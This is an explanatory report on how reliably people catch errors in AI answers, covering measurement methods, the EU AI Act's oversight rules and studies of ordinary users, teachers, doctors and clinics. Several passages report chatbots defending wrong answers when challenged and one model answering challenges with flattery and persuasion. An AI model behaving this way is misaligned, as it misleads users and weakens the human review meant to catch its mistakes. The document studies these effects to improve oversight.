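# How well people catch errors in AI answers, and whether warnings, training or review procedures help

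## What counts as catching an error, and how is it measured?

In human review of AI output, the reviewer is whoever reads the output and decides whether to accept, correct or reject it before anyone acts on it. Psychologists, computer scientists and management researchers usually measure how well reviewers do by showing people AI answers whose quality the researchers already know and counting the wrong ones they miss.

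In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a court filing with citations that an AI tool had made up. Mukunda (2026) recounts in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that the firm had policies and training on AI use, but its lawyers did not follow the policies, and a second round of review also missed the errors. Opposing lawyers found them, according to the trade-press report *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

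Employers and AI developers rely on this kind of review to stop AI mistakes, and lawmakers have begun to require it. If reviewers miss most errors, a rule requiring human review gives much less protection than it seems to.

The most detailed of these rules is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026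 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a starting date of 2 August 2028. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

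Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not say how many errors a reviewer has to catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) takes "effective" oversight to mean involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, which can be measured.

### Suspecting, checking and deciding

To stop a false citation, a reviewer at the law firm would have had to suspect that it might be wrong, look it up, and strike it out after finding nothing. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) call these three steps skepticism, verification and reliance in their review of the research, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*.

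Each step can fail on its own. A reviewer may doubt an answer but accept it anyway because the deadline is close. Another may check the answer and still miss the error, perhaps because the source repeats the same mistake. A reviewer can also reject an answer on a hunch, without checking it, and be right.

Most experiments record only the final decision. If people accept a wrong answer, the results do not show whether they suspected nothing, suspected an error but did not check, or checked but could not tell that the answer was wrong. This matters for choosing a remedy because making people more suspicious does little for those who already check but cannot spot the error.

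### The basic terms

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Both terms describe behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from trust, which is an attitude. Someone who distrusts a system may still use its answer to save time.

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects. A catch rate of 40% means the reviewer over-relied on the AI for the other 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes.

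Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can cause over-reliance, but a low catch rate does not prove it, because a reviewer who studies an answer carefully but lacks the knowledge to fault it will also miss the error. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it.

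The rates are easiest to apply when the AI gives one verdict that is either right or wrong. But a chatbot's reply may contain one false date among twenty true statements, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user can rely on some parts of a reply and reject others. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to count replies, sentences or single claims. A reviewer who corrects one of two false claims in a reply has caught half the errors if researchers count claims, but has still passed a faulty reply if they count replies.

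Reliance is also hard to measure because people often agree with the AI when they would have given the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that researchers cannot infer reliance from such cases. Many researchers therefore ask for a person's own answer, then show the AI's, then ask for a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. They also found two main ways of counting over-reliance. The broad count includes anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer, while the narrow count includes only people who had the right answer and gave it up.

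The catch rate can change a good deal depending on whether it covers all wrong AI advice or only cases where the person's first answer was right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer and deepfake videos. When a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the person kept it 80% of the time. The AI was wrong in about 23% of all cases. The person initially disagreed with its mistake in 13% of all cases, and had made the same mistake in the other 10% or so. If the people who had made the same mistake kept their answers, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, the catch rate over all wrong advice is roughly 45%. This broader rate seems better for judging review as a safeguard, because an error goes through whether the AI misled the person or the person had already made the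 same mistake. The narrower rate is better for finding out whether the AI misled people.

### Where the errors in a study come from

Some experimenters plant errors in AI outputs, either writing the mistakes themselves or having a model write them, so that they know in advance which outputs are wrong. They can then show every participant the same error, vary one feature of it and measure the effect. But planted errors may be cruder or subtler than those a model makes by itself, so these experiments cannot show how often people catch real ones. Raees and Papangelis note that 7 of their 22 studies simulated the AI altogether.

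Other studies use naturally occurring errors, mistakes the model made on its own. These errors are realistic, and if the researchers don't select which answers to include, their frequency is realistic too. However, someone must check independently whether each answer is correct, and any error this person overlooks will be counted as a correct answer. Studies also need many answers when errors are rare. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a set of 100 answers contains about two errors, too few to estimate a catch rate.

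Workplace records have a different gap, because errors that people catch early may never be recorded. Mukunda cites a database of incidents like the one at Sullivan & Cromwell that grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. It lists errors that reached a court or came close, but not the false citations that lawyers deleted beforehand, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

A compromise is to deliberately include questions that the model gets wrong. This supplies plenty of genuine mistakes but makes the error rate artificial. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had GPT-5.1 judge the prices of used cars, then built a pool of 64 listings with three right verdicts for every wrong one. The experimenters therefore chose the 75% accuracy that participants saw, and it does not measure how well the model prices cars. People who see an error in one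 of every four answers may also become warier than people who see one in fifty.

A study that shows only wrong answers is nearly useless for measuring skill, because a participant who rejects everything gets a perfect score. The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake. It gives the example of a memory test in which people see 25 faces and later say whether they recognise each of the same 25. Someone who remembers none of the faces can score 100% by answering "yes" every time.

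Studies also differ in what they ask people to do. In an advice task, participants answer a question, such as whether a car is overpriced, with an opinion from the AI, and nobody asks them to look for mistakes. In a checking task, looking for mistakes is the whole job. Participants in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, for example, had to validate information that an AI had extracted. Because they have been told to check, missing an error suggests that it was hard to see or verify, or that their attention slipped. People who follow wrong advice may simply never have considered that the AI could be wrong. Catch rates from checking tasks are therefore probably too high as estimates for people using AI to get something else done, though they may be suitable for proofreaders or auditors.

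### Why one number is not enough

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong, and a reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer rejects 4 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 9 of the 90 right ones. The reviewer therefore makes 85 correct decisions out of 100, by rejecting 4 wrong answers and accepting 81 right ones. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would make 90.

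So overall accuracy falls, while the number of errors that get through drops from 10 to 6. Here the review is worthwhile if letting one error through does more than 2.25 times (9 divided by 4) as much harm as rejecting one right answer. A false citation in a court filing surely meets that condition, if a false alarm leads only to a needless look-up.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating oversight as a signal-detection task to separate a reviewer's skill from their wariness. In this model, every answer arouses some suspicion. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so some right answers seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. In the simplest version, the suspicion levels for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width.

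Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer tells wrong answers from right ones. The criterion is the amount of suspicion that the reviewer needs before rejecting an answer. The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, with z(50%) = 0. For this reviewer z(40%) is −0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, which makes d′ about 1.03.

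If the same reviewer becomes warier without learning anything, the curves stay where they are and the criterion drops, so the reviewer flags more answers of both kinds. If the catch rate rises to 60%, z(catch rate) becomes +0.25. With d′ still at 1.03, z(false-alarm rate) must be about −0.78, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 22%. The reviewer stops two more errors but also flags about 11 more right answers.

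| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Errors let through | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | – | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Original reviewer | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 6 | 9 | 85% |
| Same reviewer, warier | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 4 | 20 | 76% |
| More sensitive reviewer | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 4 | 9 | 87% |

A study that reported only catch rates would score the last two reviewers equally. The warier one has only become more willing to say no. Anyone can do that by choice, and it helps only where a missed error is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. The more sensitive reviewer has become better at telling wrong answers from right ones, which an instruction to be careful may not achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists things that can keep people from noticing the relevant cues, including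 badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training.

Accuracy alone is also misleading. OECS compares one person who scores 84% on a memory test with another who scores 74%. Both are equally able to tell the test items apart (d′ of 2.0), and the second scores lower only because they say "yes" more readily.

The used-car experiment shows the same kind of shift in real data, but in the opposite direction. Some of the 240 participants saw only the AI's overall verdict on a price. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with an explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% with the plainest display and 66.9% with the fullest, but the catch rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, and the false-alarm rate from about 32% to 23%. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.3 for the plainest display and 0.4 for the fullest, so the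 fullest display mostly just made people readier to agree with the AI. Agreeing more often raised their accuracy because the AI was right 75% of the time, and both groups would have scored higher by accepting every verdict. The fall in the catch rate is less certain than the other results, because differences across the four groups on the wrong verdicts were within what chance could produce. However, when Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups to isolate the effect of the separate verdicts, the catch rate fell from 41.9% to 35.8%, a statistically significant drop.

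Studies of remedies for missed errors therefore have to report both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. If the catch rate rises while the false-alarm rate holds steady, reviewers have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If both rise, they may only be rejecting more answers, whether right or wrong. Published work often makes this comparison difficult. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Definitions also vary. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a "hit", so a high hit rate in their paper means few false alarms and doesn't measure how many errors people caught.

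## How often do ordinary users catch a wrong answer?

In the most direct experiments so far, ordinary people who asked a chatbot for help and got a wrong answer rejected it about 20% to 28% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when the experimenters paid people for right answers and told them after each question whether they had got it right. Both results come from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total.

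### Reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has an obvious answer that is wrong and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

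A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared next to each puzzle. Participants could ignore it, ask it as much as they liked, or overrule it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. About half of its answers were wrong.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 238 with the chatbot and 121 without it. Those with the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Their catch rate was therefore 20.2% and their false-alarm rate 7.3%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They had some ability to tell wrong advice from right, but they rarely rejected either.

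Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They count every case of following wrong advice as surrender. That seems too broad, because many people reach the chatbot's wrong answer without help. Participants without a chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. Someone who thinks of 10 cents, asks the chatbot and gets "10 cents" back has missed an error but hasn't replaced a better answer of their own.

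Comparison with the group that had no chatbot gives an estimate of how many mistakes the AI caused. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, people with access to it solved 31.5% of the puzzles, about 14 percentage points fewer than people without it. (When it was set to be right, they solved 71.0%.) They opened it on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If an unopened chatbot made no difference, it lowered the success rate on the puzzles where they did open it by roughly 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528). On this estimate, people who followed wrong advice would have been right without it in about a third of cases and wrong anyway in the rest. They missed the chatbot's error in all of these cases, but only the cases they would otherwise have got right are evidence that AI made their reasoning worse.

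Some people followed wrong advice much more often than others. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI followed it more often, and those who did better on a two-minute intelligence test followed it less often. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, but their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about 5 points higher than that of people without access.

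### Time limits, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the others had no time limit. People without a limit rejected 25.4% of the wrong advice and 19.7% of the right advice. People with the limit rejected 27.7% of the wrong advice and 32.6% of the right advice. The d′ is about 0.2 without the limit and slightly below zero with it, so under time pressure, people's rejections had little to do with whether the advice was wrong. However, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Some of the rejections may also be unfinished puzzles, because Shaw and Nave marked an answer as incorrect when the time ran out.

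The time limit had a clearer effect on final answers. Among people who opened the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice was 20.4% without the limit and 12.1% with it. In pooled data from all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected wrong advice and then found the right answer only 6.2% of the time, about 12 points below the usual rate. Time pressure seems to have left people about as likely to accept a wrong answer, but much less able to find the right one after rejecting it.

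The third experiment tested pay and feedback together on 450 people recruited online. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The other group got neither. The catch rate was 42.3% with pay and feedback and 20.0% without, and the false-alarm rate was 7.8% with them and 12.4% without. The people with pay and feedback were therefore better at telling wrong advice from right, with a d′ of about 1.2 compared with about 0.3 for the other group.

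Participants given pay and feedback still followed wrong advice 57.7% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the feedback. On a puzzle done without the chatbot, the group with pay and feedback was right 64.2% of the time and the other group 42.4%, so part of the gain probably came from trying harder at the puzzles. Feedback may also have taught people that the obvious answer is usually wrong, which would make the chatbot's wrong answers easier to spot.

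Feedback makes a large difference even without pay, as Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

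When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, so people had not learned which model to trust. Reliance tended to be high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. These figures measure trust in a model with a given record rather than how often people caught errors, because on the fifth question the model argued for the right answer with some people and the wrong one with others. The questions were also hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, about the same as tossing a coin, so participants had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the model's arguments.

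People who use a chatbot at home or at work rarely have anyone to tell them whether its answers are right, so the catch rates of 20% to 28% are probably a better guide to everyday use than the 42% rate. But people could catch more errors when more is at stake, and a wrong answer about a tax return can cost much more than 20 cents.

### Who checks when a web search is one click away?

People have little except their own reasoning to help them with puzzles of this kind, but many of the questions they ask chatbots are about facts they could look up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could click a button next to each answer to search Google for the question, or use any other source, and a browser extension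 recorded which pages they opened.

The researchers planted the wrong answers, using for each question the misleading answer that came up most often in search results. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot named the malaria mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress. One of the six planted errors is open to dispute. The chatbot said that a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000, and the answer key listed 2009. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that 2000 is correct on one reading of the question.

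On each question, 62% to 64% of participants opened at least one outside page. Most participants did the same thing every time. Not counting AI tools, 82 people (41%) opened a web page for every question, 63 (32%) never opened one, and only 54 opened one for some questions and not others. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking some answers and not others.

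Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no measurable effect on whether people checked its answer. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check the answer on outside pages and more likely to check it by asking the same chatbot further questions.

Looking things up did not clearly help either. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, perhaps because the planted errors came from search results and a quick search could seem to confirm them. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so to verify answers. But in their analysis, the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual. People who consult other AI tools may therefore already be better at catching errors, and others might gain little by copying the habit.

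These checking rates are probably higher than in everyday life. Every question came with a search button, participants earned a small bonus for accuracy, and they knew the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner. Some participants got neutral answers, and others got the same content with emojis, emotional language and an opening compliment on the question. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues stress this result because the effect on right answers was not statistically significant, but that effect was almost as large and only just missed the threshold. Warmth may make people more likely to accept whatever the chatbot tells them, which would change their criterion but not their sensitivity.

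Pak and colleagues ran a study whose measures can separate these two effects. According to Blanchard and colleagues, participants took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot that mixed made-up answers with correct ones. The experimenters varied how polite the chatbot was and scored sensitivity separately from response bias, a measure of the criterion.

### What careful and careless users do differently

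The experiments so far record what people decided but little about how they worked. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people recruited at two universities while they did three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4.

In the quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, with the chatbot in one round and without it in another. The chatbot gave a plausible but wrong ranking. In the second task, participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered details, such as "cells" in place of "particulates" in a description of what sneezing flushes out. In the third task, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the chatbot gave them 20 false claims that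 a search could expose, including wrong admission prices. Liu and colleagues instructed the model to keep giving the same wrong answers when challenged.

People ranked the survival items significantly worse with the chatbot than without it. For the other two tasks, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the finished text. This share doesn't translate directly into a catch rate, because it also falls when people cut a false detail to save space without noticing the error.

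Five differences in behaviour separated people who let many planted errors through from people who let few through:

- **Reading first.** In the summary and the trip plan, careful users often spent time near the start reading the task page before doing anything else. This behaviour never appeared in the patterns typical of careless users.
- **Pasting.** While planning the trip, careless users copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. Careful users did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
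- **Going back to the AI.** In the quiz, careless users returned to the chatbot's answer for each item they ranked, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Careful users read its answer and then did the ranking by themselves.
- **Editing.** In the summary, careless users scrolled quickly to a large block of text and pasted. Careful users made small changes at particular points.
- **Hesitating.** Nine people in the quiz paused for a long time, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted its answer.

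People who showed the last pattern did suspect something. One follow-up question was "But there is no air on the moon?", and one participant reported that the chatbot "convinced me" after a discussion. Liu and colleagues suggest that such users failed to look for outside sources, but the quiz did not allow outside sources. People who doubted the ranking could only rely on common sense or ask the chatbot that had produced it.

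Liu and colleagues found the five patterns by using software to group short stretches of activity into 154 clusters. They kept the 54 that held up on data they had set aside, and 18 of those had clearly high or low over-reliance scores. The patterns are correlations, so they don't show that reading the task first would make a careless person catch more errors. The set-up may also have encouraged carelessness, because participants had 15 minutes per task and the researchers chose tasks that people would need the chatbot's help to finish in that time.

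### The figures side by side

The table includes the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues for comparison, because it used mistakes that the AI had made by itself.

| Study and task | Wrong answers | What the researchers counted | Result | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles, first experiment | Planted; the obvious wrong answer | Wrong advice rejected after opening the chatbot | 20.2% | 7.3% |
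| Second experiment, no time limit | Same | Same | 25.4% | 19.7% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | Same | Same | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | Same | Same | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | Same | Same | 42.3% | 7.8% |
| Mishra and colleagues, used-car prices | GPT-5.1's own errors | Wrong verdicts rejected | 35.4% to 43.8% | About 23% to 32% |
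| Jones and colleagues, two-choice questions | Model instructed to argue for wrong answers | People persuaded by a model with a record of being wrong | 48% without feedback, 21% with it | – |
| Yazan and colleagues, questions of fact | Planted; common errors from search results | People who opened an outside page, per question | 62% to 64% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, summary and trip plan | Planted; 11 and 20 false details | Planted errors left in the finished text | A score for each person, no overall rate | – |

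An average of these results would have no clear meaning because the researchers counted different things. Even the catch rates in the first six rows cover different situations. Shaw and Nave's rates include only puzzles for which people chose to open the chatbot, while the used-car experiment showed everyone the AI's verdict.

The rates also depend on how much people know. About half of Shaw and Nave's participants would have got a typical puzzle wrong without AI, and easier puzzles would probably have produced a higher catch rate even if people were no more careful. The share of AI answers that were wrong also differed, at about half in the puzzle experiments and a quarter in the used-car experiment. Question format matters too, because a multiple-choice question without a "don't know" option forces people to choose an answer. Even when they can admit ignorance, AI advice makes them less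 willing to do so, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

Better models change which errors are left for people to catch. Yazan and colleagues first planned to use questions that chatbots had recently failed, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves. They looked for questions with tricky wording or conflicting sources, which the models still got wrong. Participants did worst on the question about internet access, where the sources disagreed most.

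## Do professionals catch more, in tests and at work?

Professionals usually know more about the subject than people who solve puzzles with a chatbot, and many of them check work as part of their job, but they still miss many errors. In the most direct test, people with teaching experience caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's scores for teaching videos. In Kenyan clinics, health workers did not act on 42% of the harmful recommendations that an AI system gave them. Both figures are close to the 42% that ordinary people reached on puzzles with pay and feedback. However, the tasks differ too much to rank the groups, and results were more favourable in a trial with heart doctors.

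### Experts with instructions to check

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with a degree and some teaching experience to check an AI judge of teaching videos. The judge, which runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scores each video from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing, and gives reasons for each score.

The participants first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without the AI. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, not copy them. They did not know that the researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points away from the original.

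Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught when an expert rated their agreement as 1 or 2. By this measure, the experts caught 44% of 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores, for a d′ of about 1.1. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers had a d′ of about 1.2 with pay and feedback. With no pay, feedback or time limit, their d′ was between 0.2 and 0.6. The experts got no feedback, so they seem to have done better than ordinary people in a similar position, but an explicit instruction to look for mistakes may explain some of the difference.

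The experts caught larger errors more often. They objected to 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. On a five-point scale, a four-point error turns the best score into the worst or the worst into the best.

Some of the misses may be differences of opinion, since the experts agreed only moderately with each other when they scored the videos alone. The misses also include cases where an expert rated their agreement with a planted score as a neutral 3. Counting a 3 as an objection would have raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

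Other features of the test made the errors easier to find than many real ones. The researchers planted 34 errors and then dropped eight, because the experts' scores gave no clear verdict or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. Professionals face both kinds of error at work. Outside knowledge was needed for a video on cell division, which placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI judge spotted the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it alone, and one remarked that they did not know enough biology to judge.

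Objecting to a score also had little effect on the final result. The experts changed their own score in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was right. This did not matter much here, because the experts had already given their own scores, and a wrong AI score could do harm only if they moved towards it. Of the changes they made after seeing a planted error, 17% were towards the AI's score. A reviewer who starts from an AI draft has no earlier answer of their own to keep, so any error they leave alone stays in the text.

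### Doctors with wrong advice

Dong and colleagues asked their experts to judge the AI, whereas a doctor who consults a chatbot about a patient is trying to reach a diagnosis and has to notice any errors along the way.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this situation with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual medical references. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to use the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

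Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted gap of about 18 points.

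These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases had no error. If the physicians did as well on those three cases as the first group did, the whole gap comes from the other three. Their first-choice diagnosis would then have been right in roughly 54% to 62% of the cases with faulty advice, compared with about 90% for physicians with good advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so this gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, scores differed by about 40 points between right and wrong advice, but wrong advice lowered them by only about 14 points. Bad advice probably also lowered the physicians' scores by less than the gap between the two groups.

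The trial does not give a catch rate either, because a physician who reached the right diagnosis in a case with faulty advice may have spotted the error or may never have opened the advice.

All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Qazi and colleagues stress that the errors lowered performance even among people with this training. However, the trial compared good advice with bad and had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helps.

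Researchers had seen similar effects with older AI systems that read medical images. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that mammogram readers were much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, lists that experiment and the trial in Pakistan among the evidence that relying on AI can harm doctors' performance. Sánchez thinks this evidence is too thin to establish how large or lasting the harm is, because it comes from single studies or from designs with clear limits.

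### Cardiologists who did better with AI

The most favourable result comes from a trial at Stanford University, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026). Nine general cardiologists reviewed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one alone and one with AMIE, an experimental medical system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. AMIE supplied a complete written assessment, and the cardiologist could question it in a chat window. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

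The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE's help and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties.

The cardiologists reported hallucinations by AMIE, meaning statements with no basis in the records, in about 8% of cases. They thought the hallucinations in 6.5% of cases were likely to matter clinically. In one case, AMIE described abnormal muscle growth inside the heart that no scan report mentioned, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it.

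O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most hallucinations. Their data cannot show this, because they counted only the hallucinations that cardiologists reported and left out any they missed. Measuring the share that cardiologists catch would require an independent check of everything AMIE wrote.

The specialists' verdicts allow a rough estimate of the range for the catch rate. The cardiologists reported significant hallucinations in seven cases, and the specialists later found significant errors in 14 of the 107 assisted assessments. Assuming the specialists overlooked nothing, the cardiologists caught about a third of AMIE's significant errors (7 out of 21) if AMIE caused all 14, and all of them if the cardiologists made those 14 mistakes themselves. The trial is better evidence that AMIE's help prevented more damage than its uncaught errors caused, which may matter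 more than the catch rate to a hospital deciding whether to use such a system.

The cardiologists could also check AMIE's answers against the original scans and heart tracings, while AMIE had only written test reports. Few people who check a chatbot's answer have better evidence than the chatbot had.

Asking the AI about a suspicious claim worked for these cardiologists, but it is less reliable than looking at a scan. Liu and colleagues' chatbot, which was instructed to defend its wrong answers, persuaded some users to drop justified doubts. Models can also do this without such instructions. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which a model responded with flattery and other kinds of persuasion when management consultants challenged its mistakes. If a model withdraws a claim when challenged, that is weak evidence of an error unless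 it would have kept a correct claim under the same challenge.

Sánchez reports on a larger trial, of breast-cancer screening in Sweden. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. It caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8%, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so AI support did not raise the rate of false alarms. As in the cardiology trial, the results show how well people and AI did together, but not how often the radiologists overruled the AI when it was wrong.

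Professionals can also do worse by rejecting correct AI answers. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so in many cases the physicians with access could have used a better answer from it but did not.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

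Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, looked at records of ordinary work at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, rather than at an experiment, where people know that someone is studying their decisions. The staff were mostly clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. From July to September 2024, they could click a button during a consultation to get advice from GPT-4o, which is now well out of date.

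A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469 of these consultations. The panel found a potentially harmful AI recommendation in 115 (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. The clinicians had fully adopted 25 of these recommendations, partly adopted 42 and not acted on 48. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

Field data rarely allow a catch rate to be calculated, but these do because the panel examined a sample of all the advice, not only the advice that drew complaints. Even so, 42% (48 out of 115) may well be too high. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of all consultations, and a clinician who ignores all its advice avoids the harmful advice without noticing anything wrong with it.

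Agweyu and colleagues also reported that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the helpful ones. At face value, the clinicians did worse than chance at telling the two apart.

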